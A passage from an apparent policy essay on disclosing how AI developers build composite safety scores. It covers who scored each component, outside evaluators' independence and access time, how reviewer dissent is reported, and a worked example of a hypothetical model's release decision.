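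The disclosure should say whether internal staff, an outside organization or an AI model scored each component. Anthropic, for example, used its own models to produce the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. If an outside organization did the scoring, readers also need to know about any payments from the developer, any other business between the two, how many days the organization had for the work, and whether the developer could edit its findings.

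Disagreements need more care because, in a team of four, readers inside the company could easily guess who had objected. Dissenters should therefore be able to decide whether the report gives their role. Some people may also stay silent if they know their words will become public, but reporting the substance of a disagreement without names reduces this problem. A manager may also pick reviewers who rarely object. This is harder to solve, but readers might notice if a company's reviewers never disagreed.

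For Model A, the developer could cover all of this in a few sentences. The head of safety set equal weights a month before testing. Internal staff scored biology and cyber, and an outside evaluator with 20 business days of access scored loss of control. Two of the five reviewers thought loss of control should count for half of the composite, which would have lowered it from 75 to 66.25 and blocked the release. The chief executive sided with the other three, and the report includes her reasons and the reviewers' reasons.
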